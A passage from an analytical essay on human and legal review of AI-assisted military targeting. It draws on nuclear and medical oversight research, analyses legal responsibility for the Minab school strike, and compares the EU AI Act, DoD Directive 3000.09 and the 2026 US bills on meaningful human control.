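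The Halden group later tested whether it mattered where the adviser sat. As Kaarstad and colleagues recount, five licensed crews each went through six complex scenarios, with the adviser beside the supervisor, at a separate desk or in another room. He could see the plant's data and hear the crew from all three places. His location did not affect how well the crews performed, but expert observers judged that he gave more independent advice from the other room. The crews fell into *groupthink*, in which a group's wish to agree stops it from weighing alternatives, most often when he was in the same room, but also when he was elsewhere.

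Another Halden experiment concerned software that checks whether each step of a procedure has been met. Bye reports that the participants, who were not licensed operators, noticed when it wrongly showed a red cross but not when it wrongly showed a green tick. In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, a crew whose training and rules required them to check everything did not make this mistake. That is encouraging for staff who work with targeting software, though checking everything takes time.

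### What carries over to targeting

The pharmacist's counterpart in targeting is someone who knows things the commander does not and joins the discussion while the plan is still easy to change. An imagery analyst who can order a new picture and a lawyer who suggests a night strike during planning both fit that description. A lawyer who reads a finished folder moments before the strike is more like the second nurse.

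The nuclear experience complicates Huntley's advice that lawyers should be present throughout. Being present makes an adviser better informed and more credible, but a lawyer who spends months helping a team find targets may start to think like the team. An adviser in another room may judge more independently, provided the commander can hear the advice. The Halden adviser could see and hear everything the crew did. The video analysts who watched the vehicles in Uruzgan also worked remotely, but they had no way to speak to the commander.

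MASAI suggests that a headquarters could save its scarcest reviewers for the riskiest targets instead of giving every folder the same brief look. Scoring that risk would be difficult, however, because the relevant evidence may not be in the data. In cancer screening, the software draws a radiologist's attention to cancers that are visible in the image. At Minab, the evidence was missing from the database entry, so a score based only on that entry might have rated the school as a routine naval building and sent it for less review. Researchers could also check MASAI's scores against what happened to the patients, but no comparable test appears to have been published for a targeting system.

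Medicine and military targeting differ mainly in how well outcomes can be checked. When a radiologist recalls a woman, tests show whether she has cancer. A missed cancer usually comes to light later, and the Swedish researchers could find it in a cancer registry. Leape's team warned that patients' records rarely mention near misses, but the military's casualty files from Iraq and Syria were far less complete. Reviewers in a strike cell may therefore never learn which of their approvals were wrong or which objections were right, and cannot adjust their judgement as the radiologists could.

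A headquarters could narrow this gap by following up a random sample of its decisions, including the targets it rejected. Some months later, investigators who had no part in the decisions would establish what had been at each site. The rejected targets may be easier to investigate because the buildings would still be standing.

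## Who is held responsible for a reviewed decision

Following up on past strikes can show that a decision was wrong, but not who is responsible for it. Several people will have contributed to the decision, such as an analyst who described the building, a lawyer who raised no objection and a commander who gave the approval. Software may have put the building on the target list. An armed force can discipline its members, a court can convict them, and other states can demand that their government repair the harm, but each requires different evidence.

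### How responsibility is divided

The approving commander bears the most responsibility because the decision is the commander's. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the school at Minab, argues that targeting officers and military lawyers share the duty to verify a target.

A lawyer or analyst could also be an accomplice to a war crime. In the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone considered it enough that a helper was aware of a substantial likelihood of assisting a crime. By that standard, a lawyer could be guilty of helping a commander attack the rocket warehouse if both knew it had become a clinic, but not if the lawyer cleared the attack in good faith from an outdated folder.

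A software supplier is harder to hold responsible. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that military planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and can have it flag old data. In Bo's view, failing to set this up properly would breach the armed force's duty to take precautions. US law also protects military suppliers. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer is generally not liable for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail, if the product matched the design and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how courts would apply this to targeting software that the supplier keeps updating.

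The state is responsible for the actions of its armed forces and of contractors who act under its direction or control. Under rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state that breaks international law must stop the violation and repair the harm, even if nobody has worked out which officer made the mistake.

### When a mistake is a war crime

A war crime requires both a serious breach of the law of war and a guilty state of mind. Hathaway and Khan, who studied US casualty files, show that courts and lawyers disagree about which states of mind count. The main dispute is whether *recklessness* counts. A reckless person consciously takes an unjustifiable risk, while a *negligent* person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

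Suppose that the warehouse has become a clinic and the commander orders the strike.

| What the commander believed | War crime under the International Criminal Court's statute? | War crime if recklessness is enough? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It might well be a clinic, but the strike was worth the risk | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| It was a rocket store, though nobody had checked an old record | No | No | Yes |
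| It was a rocket store, and staff had made every feasible check | No | No | Probably not |

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake can be a defence even if it is unreasonable. But the International Committee of the Red Cross has held for decades that recklessness is enough for the most serious war crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed in the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, holding that recklessly attacking civilians counts as attacking them "wilfully". Hathaway and Khan think this is the general rule, and argue that the International Criminal Court has a stricter test because it is a last resort for the gravest cases.

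The legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects that if intent included recklessness, commanders could be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians whenever they knowingly accepted lawful collateral damage. Hathaway and Khan consider collateral damage a separate issue. Ohlin instead proposes a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians, which would make the law clearer but would require states to agree to it.

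Under these rules, a reviewer can change the commander's legal position without changing the strike. If a lawyer warns that the building may be a clinic, a commander who goes ahead can no longer claim ignorance of the risk. If the lawyer approves the folder, the commander's belief looks more reasonable. A commander who worries mainly about prosecution therefore has some reason not to ask for a lawyer's opinion.

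Colonel Klein reportedly consulted no lawyer before ordering the strike on the Kunduz tankers. German federal prosecutors closed the case against him in 2010, having found that he believed only insurgents were near the tankers. A written warning that the crowd might include civilians would have made that belief harder to defend, though there is no evidence that Klein avoided consulting a lawyer for this reason.

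### Four legal views of Minab

Analysts of the Minab strike largely agree that the United States broke the law of war but disagree on whether anyone committed a crime. Just Security finds a breach of the duty to verify targets, since ordinary satellite images showed that the building was used as a school. But it considers a war crime unlikely, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known this. It considers *dereliction of duty*, an offence in US military law that covers negligence, a better fit. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person knew, or should have known, that they had a duty to update the data and failed to do so. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian intelligence analyst or a supplier's engineer could not be charged with it.

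Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the strike could be a war crime if the people responsible were reckless. More than 100 US-based experts in international law took the same position in a joint statement in April 2026. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, acknowledges that a US court-martial would probably not reach that conclusion. The US military generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately", and its criminal code has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge people with ordinary offences such as murder.

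Bo goes further, arguing that the failures were so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. But people who did not look can miss even obvious failures, and failing to look may be only negligence.

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is much lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded US forces had aimed at the building. They could have done so without knowing it was a school. According to Crust News, the mission also found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", which would move the case towards recklessness. The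 State Department said the report was not credible.

The most important evidence about recklessness may be CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence. If it is accurate, they knew that some entries might be wrong. They could reply that the risk for any one target was small. In the invented example from the section on Minab, only one flagged target in 100 had become a civilian building. A 1 per cent risk is hard to call a substantial likelihood. But if a commander strikes 400 such targets without checking them, and the risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian building is

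1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent

An officer who approved one strike might only have been careless, but the person who decided to skip all 400 checks accepted a near certainty that at least one strike would go wrong. Investigators who examine only the strike on the school could miss the more serious decision to skip the checks.

### The state's responsibility for repeated mistakes

Hathaway makes a similar argument about states. She distinguishes reckless individuals from systems that make mistakes predictable, for example by giving staff a few seconds of video and no way to see inside a building. Prosecuting individuals does little to change such a system because often no one in particular is responsible for fixing it.

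All states have joined the Geneva Conventions, whose first article requires them to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. Hathaway reads this as a duty to find and correct the causes of repeated mistakes, even if no single strike was reckless. This reading is plausible but unsettled. The US has resisted a different broad reading of the same article, one about the conduct of partner forces. Hathaway also accepts that lawyers have traditionally looked for violations in individual strikes.

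The law on proportionality shows why she wants a change. US forces attacked two snipers at al-Jadida in Mosul without knowing that the building held civilians and a weapons cache, and 101 civilians died. The military considered the strike proportionate because the law compares the military advantage with the expected harm, not the actual harm. If a force makes the same mistake a month later, the new strike is judged without regard to the earlier one.

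Hathaway suggests comparing predictions with results and using the difference to adjust later estimates. In an invented example, a force that predicted 50 civilian deaths in a year and caused 100 would double its estimates the following year. She acknowledges that reliable casualty figures are hard to get and that proportionality is not usually treated as arithmetic. Her scheme would also reward a force for undercounting civilian deaths, which the coalition did in Iraq and Syria, so independent investigators would need to do the counting.

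### The reviewer as a witness

Supporters of embedded review can argue that it improves accountability even when it fails to prevent a mistake, because it leaves a record and a witness. Some of the investigations support this. Without the video analysts' messages from Uruzgan, people outside the drone crew might never have known that someone had reported children. After Baghuz, a lawyer's order to preserve video saved evidence that might otherwise have been lost.

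But records are useful only if they are complete and accurate. According to Hathaway and Khan, the military dismissed more than half of the casualty reports it rejected because it could find no record of a strike in the area, but its logs were often wrong. One log gave coordinates more than eight kilometres from the target, on the opposite side of Mosul. Another target was 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, but the logged coordinates were for a field more than 100 kilometres to the south-east. When Khan went to court for the files, documents were missing or incomplete for 68 incidents in an index of 130 records.

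Reviewers may also help produce a misleading record. In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton found credible information that 25 current or former members of the armed forces were involved in unlawfully killing 39 people in Afghanistan. It concluded that special forces had routinely embellished operational reports to make killings appear to comply with the rules of engagement. Legal officers reportedly helped word some of the reports. They could have done so without knowing the facts were false, and their careful wording would have made a false report more convincing.

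The inquiry found no evidence that commanders knew of the killings or were recklessly indifferent to them, but it held many of them morally responsible for what happened under their command. By hiding the crimes from commanders, the false reports also helped protect those commanders from criminal liability. Most of the killings took place on ground operations, but false reports could have the same effect in a strike cell if the only record is an account that its own members write afterwards.

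### Advice as a shield

Critics can argue the opposite, that review spreads responsibility so widely that nobody answers for the result. The commander relied on the lawyer, who relied on the analyst, who relied on a database. Just Security concludes that a legal review based on the old data would not have exposed the error at Minab, and calls this a systemic rather than an individual failure. That may be fair to the lawyer, but the same defense could be made for everyone else in the chain.

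The law partly supports the claim that advice protects the person who receives it. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake about the law excuses conduct only in narrow circumstances. But in 2005, after the controversy over the Justice Department's opinions on interrogation, Congress helped protect interrogators by making good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in deciding whether a reasonable person would have known that a practice was unlawful. That law does not cover air strikes, and prosecutions are so rare that courts have largely not tested how much a lawyer's approval would protect a commander who ordered one.

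It is also difficult to blame review for the lack of convictions, because convictions are rare even without it. Klein had no legal advice, the crew that fired on the Kunduz hospital had no lawyer on board, and no court convicted anyone over either strike. In the hospital case, the Pentagon said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. This narrow view of intent seems to matter more than how many people approved a strike. Kumar adds that US inquiries from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz in 2019 did not investigate strikes as possible war crimes.

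### Blame for the nearest person

Responsibility can also fall too heavily on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the human protects the system. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where investigators blamed the operators although a misleading light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

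A legal adviser who has 86 seconds to check an AI-generated target is in a similar position. The lawyer cannot inspect the software or the original intelligence but can later appear in the file as the person who raised no objection. Adding a reviewer who lacks enough time or information could therefore make an organisation look more accountable while mainly giving it someone to blame.

Not everyone who takes the blame is a moral crumple zone. The drone crew at Uruzgan did weaken one warning and withhold another. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, although out-of-date databases also contributed to the mistake. The useful test is whether the person could have noticed the problem and acted on it (*v* and *f* in the earlier model).

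Officials attributed the Minab school strike to human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by the legal researcher Natali Gbele, objects that this label can hide software's role in selecting and presenting information. She argues that commanders who use AI to find targets have a duty to verify the system's reliability as well as the target. On this view, human approval is not enough if nobody can examine the result being approved. However, blaming the software can be just as misleading if commanders chose to use old data or ignored the software's warnings.

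### What a useful record would contain

To tell these explanations apart, investigators need a record that staff make before anyone knows how the strike turned out.

| Entry | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| What the AI proposed, its score or ranking, the software version and the date of each piece of data | Whether the error came from the software or from the data |
| What the reviewer saw, including any warnings | Whether the error was visible |
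| When the reviewer opened and closed each item | How long the check took |
| The advice in the reviewer's own words, and the facts it assumed | Whether the reviewer objected, and how clearly |
| The commander's decision and the reason for overriding any objection or warning | Whether the commander knowingly accepted a risk |
| The expected harm and, later, the actual harm | Whether the estimates were reliable |

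For example, such a record could settle the dispute over how carefully Israeli officers checked Lavender's targets. At Minab, it would show whether the warnings about old data had appeared on a lawyer's screen.

Software could fill in most of these entries automatically. Only the advice and the reasons for overriding it would need much writing. In the earlier example, a reviewer raised about 43 objections to 1,000 proposals. If a commander overrode every objection and spent two minutes explaining each override, the writing would take less than an hour and a half. This is a modest burden for planned strikes, though in an emergency the commander might have to dictate a reason and complete it later.

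Staff who know that investigators may read their words could write defensively or give their real advice in unrecorded conversations. A rule that only recorded advice counts would reduce this problem but not remove it, which makes the automatic entries particularly valuable. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, a technology that makes later changes easy to detect. This would reveal tampering but not entries that were false when written, so investigators would still need the original video and messages.

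Somebody outside the unit needs to hold a copy of its records. Hathaway and Khan found that units often investigated their own strikes, and one special operations unit dismissed a report in a single paragraph. Hathaway recommends an independent investigation team, and discipline for people who fail to keep proper records. Punishing someone for a missing log is less likely to make soldiers hesitate in combat than punishing someone for a bad strike.

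### Disclosure after recent strikes

Even a good record does little for public accountability if it stays secret. The US military released a large file on Uruzgan and a report on the Kunduz hospital, but only a summary of its review of Baghuz. After the September 2025 boat strike, it disclosed that the commander had consulted a lawyer but not what the lawyer said.

The Pentagon has released much less about Minab. In July 2026 more than two dozen Democratic senators requested the complete investigation report for Congress and an unclassified version for the public by 20 July, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They also wanted a plan to prevent another such strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing.

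In October, Crust News cited Bloomberg reporting that the investigation had been nearly finished for months. According to this account, the unpublished report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI, which would give AI a larger role than officials first suggested. The account does not show whether it was analysts, lawyers or commanders who relied too heavily on AI, or whether the software had warned them. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the midterm elections.

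The Pentagon may have good reason to keep some of the evidence secret, such as how it gathers intelligence during a war. It could still publish the dates of the images, the number of reviewers and the time they spent. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports a less reassuring reason for one delay. A source told CNN that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

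That agency would normally have carried out the detailed review that commanders did not order for Minab. It also maintained the faulty database entry, which was a good reason to have an outside officer investigate. That officer's findings are still secret, and the public does not know whether a lawyer reviewed the target, what any lawyer advised, or who decided to go ahead without checking the entry.

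## What laws and proposals require of reviewers

A law can require a person to approve every strike without giving that person much chance of finding a mistake. In the earlier model, a reviewer needs information that conflicts with a wrong proposal, enough time and competence to notice the conflict, and enough authority for someone to act on the warning. The reviewer also needs independence from the people who want approval and from the system that made the proposal. Existing rules and the bills before Congress in 2026 deal mostly with competence and authority. They cover information less and independence hardly at all, and none sets a minimum review time.

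### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets some of the most detailed oversight duties for civilian AI. It classes certain uses as *high-risk*, including some in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

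Suppose an immigration office uses software to assess asylum claims. The provider must explain where the software performs badly, and the office must appoint a caseworker with the power to reject its output. Neither article limits how many claims the caseworker has to check in an hour, though a court might read "support" to include adequate staffing. The articles also guarantee information about the software, but they don't entitle the caseworker to evidence about the applicant that the software lacked.

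Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it should not fall on providers alone. Automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and heavy workloads or poor incentives can cause it as well as bad design. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer relied too much on the software requires knowing what the right decision was. Awareness may not help much either, since a background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice in the West Point comparison.

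The Act's strictest review rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a camera network that matches faces to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires any independence between reviewers. However, two people who compare the same blurred image with the same passport photograph can easily make the same mistake, especially if both know that the software has reported a match. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement for some of the most likely users (police, border, migration and asylum authorities) where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

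The EU AI Act does not apply to a strike cell, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its high-risk duties do not apply to civilian systems yet either. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, such as asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

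### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that the people who order or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use, but it does not define an appropriate level. Operators must also be trained and have controls they can understand and use to switch functions on and off. The directive therefore provides for some competence, authority and information about the weapon, but it does not require a minimum review time or an independent reviewer.

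The directive also leaves out most decision support. Suppose software proposes the rocket warehouse as a target, an officer accepts the proposal after 20 seconds, and a ship fires a missile at the coordinates. The directive limits what the missile may do by itself but does not regulate how the officer came to accept the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* cites a 2025 report by Congress's research service, which noted that the policy focuses on how people make decisions when they use an autonomous weapon.

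The defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, so it is easier to change than a law. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That would make the policy harder to change but would not extend it to targeting software.

### The bills of 2026

Military AI became a political issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic wanted in its contract, designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. In May and June, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but none comprehensively defines meaningful control.

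Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), explicitly covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the Pentagon used such software in an operation, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had undergone testing and legal review and that it kept adequate logs. The people who decide on its recommendations would need:

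- training in what the software can do and how it fails
- access to the information behind its significant recommendations
- the "authority and practical ability" to override it
- a procedure for sending doubtful outputs to someone else for review

A court or inspector could argue that an officer with 20 seconds to decide has no practical ability to override anything, so this wording may give officers a little more time. But the bill grants the right to information only "to the extent technically feasible". If nobody can explain why a model ranked one warehouse above another, the Pentagon might comply while giving officers very little information.

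A more basic gap is that the bill gives these protections to the "accountable human decision-maker". A legal adviser has no power to decide, so the bill does not clearly entitle the adviser to the same information. It requires legal review of the software before deployment, but not of each target.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to assess whether the software's outputs comply with US and international law, and would require testers to include a realistic civilian presence in their tests. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Another bill, by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or degrades people's performance. That study could provide some of the evidence missing from experiments on cadets and online workers.

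Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but only in extraordinary circumstances and if the weapon made errors no more often than trained human operators. This test limits the error rate but not the total number of errors. Just Security reports that US forces selected about ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have processed before Maven. If the error rate stayed the same, selecting ten times as many targets would produce ten times as many wrong ones.

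### The defence authorisation bill

The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the AI provisions in the committee's version largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's version also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

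The Senate text would require autonomous weapons and targeting AI to leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Staff would receive training in how to question and override the software, and the Pentagon would keep a record of the software's failures. The text also includes Slotkin's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but omits the waiver.

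Its definition of responsibility suits weapons better than decision support. The definition depends partly on whether a person can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Software that only recommends targets uses no force, so an officer could arguably meet this part of the definition without examining any recommendations.

The House version addresses decision support more directly and would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes subcommittee language that includes software for developing targets and choosing weapons. The update would have to cover human intervention, training and audit trails, but the Pentagon would decide what each meant in practice.

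Neither version appears to be law yet. The House passed its bill in July on a mainly party-line vote (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked the bill from moving forward that month because they objected to the handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. Congress often agrees on a final text in December or January, so any of these provisions could still change or disappear.

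The table compares what each text would secure for the person who reviews or approves an AI system's output.

| Text | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (civilian only, not yet applicable) | About the system and its output | No | Yes | Yes | Only for some biometric matches |
| Directive 3000.09 | About the weapon | No | Training | Can switch functions off | No |
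| Gillibrand's bill | Basis for recommendations, if feasible | Perhaps implied | Training | Yes | No |
| Senate defence bill | Operational context of the weapon | No | Training | Yes | No |
| House defence bill | Audit trails, details left to the Pentagon | No | Training, details left to the Pentagon | Intervention, details left to the Pentagon | No |

Existing US law protects the independence of the services' top lawyers, but the AI provisions do not similarly protect a lawyer or analyst who objects to a software recommendation. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I does not protect them either, because it only requires legal advisers to be available.

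### The cost of more time

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pace of the war with Iran explains the concern. In a sworn declaration from June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer described how Grok, xAI's language model, had contributed to Maven workflows that helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one target every 173 seconds. Just Security also cites Airwars' count of 17,000 targets struck by US and Israeli forces in 40 days, or 425 a day.

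The obvious remedy is to guarantee each reviewer more time, and the main objection is that this would cost speed and lives. A launcher that survives because a lawyer is still reading may fire at a city or a ship. Supporters of faster targeting can add that AI may itself protect civilians, for example by helping commanders see who lives near a target. The objection is persuasive for some targets. Suppose that half an hour of extra review for each of 100 mobile launchers prevents one mistaken strike that would have killed ten civilians, but lets four launchers fire first and kill five people each. The review saves ten lives and costs 20. If the targets are 100 buildings that pose no immediate threat, the same review saves ten lives and costs none. (These figures are invented.)

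The number of reviewers is a much smaller obstacle. At 425 targets a day, half an hour of legal review per target would take about 213 hours, or 27 lawyers working eight-hour days. The United States would need fewer, since the count includes Israeli targets. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 63 lawyers, or a smaller team that started earlier. The Pentagon could probably have found enough lawyers, since it had approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

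A minimum review time could therefore apply to fixed targets, with a faster procedure for urgent ones. This would give commanders a reason to call more targets urgent, so someone else would have to confirm the urgency, as with claims of self-defence. Reviewers could also easily meet the minimum by leaving a file open, so it would work better alongside a specific task, such as obtaining a recent image of the building.

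### Proposals from legal scholars

Legal scholars have mostly proposed moving oversight to earlier stages of targeting. Dorsey and Bo argue that decision-support systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, even though a person still gives the final approval. They urge regulators, armed forces and engineers to address these systems as well, instead of concentrating on autonomous weapons. In practice, that would mean placing duties on the analyst who turns a software suggestion into a target nomination, before there is a target folder for a lawyer to review.

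Just Security makes the related criticism that the Senate bills focus on the decision to use force, although AI can introduce an error while staff are developing the target. The article recommends testing whether targeting software can recognise civilian buildings and flag patterns of civilian life, as well as testing its technical accuracy. It also notes that none of the bills systematically requires an assessment of likely civilian harm before the Pentagon deploys a system, or deals with reviews of strikes in which AI contributed to such harm.

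Kelly's bill would at least require the Pentagon to have an office for reducing civilian harm. But Hegseth cut most of the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence despite the law behind it. If a law creates reviewers without specifying their number, budget or access to targeting data, their office may continue to exist but be able to do little reviewing.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. One way to do that would be to plant known errors among real cases and measure how many the overseers catch, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images. This would test whether overseers' time and information are together sufficient, so legislators would not have to guess how many minutes a review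 needs. A targeting headquarters would need to make sure that nobody could act on a planted folder, and catching planted errors would not prove that reviewers could detect errors that none of their data reveals.

Arms control specialists quoted in Responsible Statecraft welcomed Gillibrand's bill and another Senate proposal but warned that workarounds could make them ineffective. Gillibrand's bill, for instance, would let the Pentagon tell Congress about a new use of high-consequence AI up to 48 hours after first deploying it, if the defence secretary declared extraordinary circumstances.

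Congress can also seek information without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians. For judging how well staff review the software's recommendations, the most useful answers would be how long they spend on each one, how many they reject, and whether they can see evidence that the software did not use.

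### Software that checks targets

If people have too little time, software could do some of the checking. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early version in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). An "ethical governor" inside an armed robot would compare each planned attack with rules based on the law of war and block any attack that broke them. Software could check target lists in the same way, and Palantir's changes to its software after Minab move toward this. A language model could even draft the legal assessment of a strike for a lawyer to edit.

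The value of such a check depends heavily on where its data come from. A governor that relied on the robot's own sensors would allow an attack on a clinic if those sensors had misidentified it as a rocket store.

| Automated check | Data it uses | Error it could catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare coordinates with the no-strike list | A separate list | A listed hospital, as at Kunduz | A school missing from the list |
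| Compare the target's description with a current map | Data from outside the folder | A school recorded as a depot | A change of use that no map shows |
| Check the age of the evidence | Dates in the folder | An entry nobody has updated for years | A recent report that is wrong |
| Draft a legal assessment | Usually the folder itself | A missing step or an unsupported claim | A false claim that looks well supported |

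Map comparison is the most promising of these for errors like the one at Minab, because it brings in different data. Staff would need a copy of the map on a military network, since looking up coordinates on a public website could reveal a planned strike. An enemy could also label a barracks as a clinic on a map that anyone can edit. Staff should therefore respond to a mismatch by getting a fresh image or calling someone who knows the area, rather than by automatically cancelling the strike.

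Automated legal drafting looks less useful as a safeguard. A model that reads only the folder can flag a missing explanation of how the warehouse helps the enemy, but it can't detect that the rockets are no longer there. A lawyer who reads a fluent draft first may also never form a separate view. This problem would be smaller if the model instead listed missing evidence and arguments against the strike.

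A checker built on a different company's model could still miss the first model's errors, because models often make the same mistakes and both might use the same database. None of the provisions that Just Security describes requires an automated check to use different data from the system it checks. For fixed targets, a short rule could require that at least one check before approval use a source that played no part in the nomination, and that the record name that source and give its date.
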